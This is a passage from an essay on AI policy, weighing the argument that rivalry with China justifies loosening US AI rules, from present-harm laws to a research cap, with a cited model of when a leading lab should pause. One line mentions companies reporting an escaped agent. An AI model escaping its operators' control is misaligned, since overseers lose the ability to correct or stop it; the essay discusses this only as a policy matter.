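Politicians and companies also use the rivalry to oppose domestic laws. In its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The December 2025 order against state AI laws also described a race with adversaries. Roussel and colleagues quote an American Enterprise Institute article warning that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the race story comes from the technology industry, which has an obvious interest in lighter rules. That interest is a reason to check the argument, but it does not make the argument wrong.

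Rivalry with China is a weak argument against most laws on present harms. Protecting teenagers from a companion chatbot takes only some staff time away from a company's frontier research. China's review of chatbots has not stopped its industry from growing. Requiring an American company to report an escaped agent or publish a safety framework hardly puts it at a greater disadvantage.

The argument from rivalry with China is more convincing against a cap on American research, such as the one in California's SB 27, because the cap would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Whether the cap would still be worthwhile depends on how far ahead the American companies are and how bad a catastrophe would be. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, the leader does better to pause even if its rival keeps racing, as long as it considers a catastrophe at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory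 is good. The pause in their model is temporary, so the leader would still have a 62% chance of finishing first. A country with a smaller lead, or one that paused for decades, could not count on the same odds.
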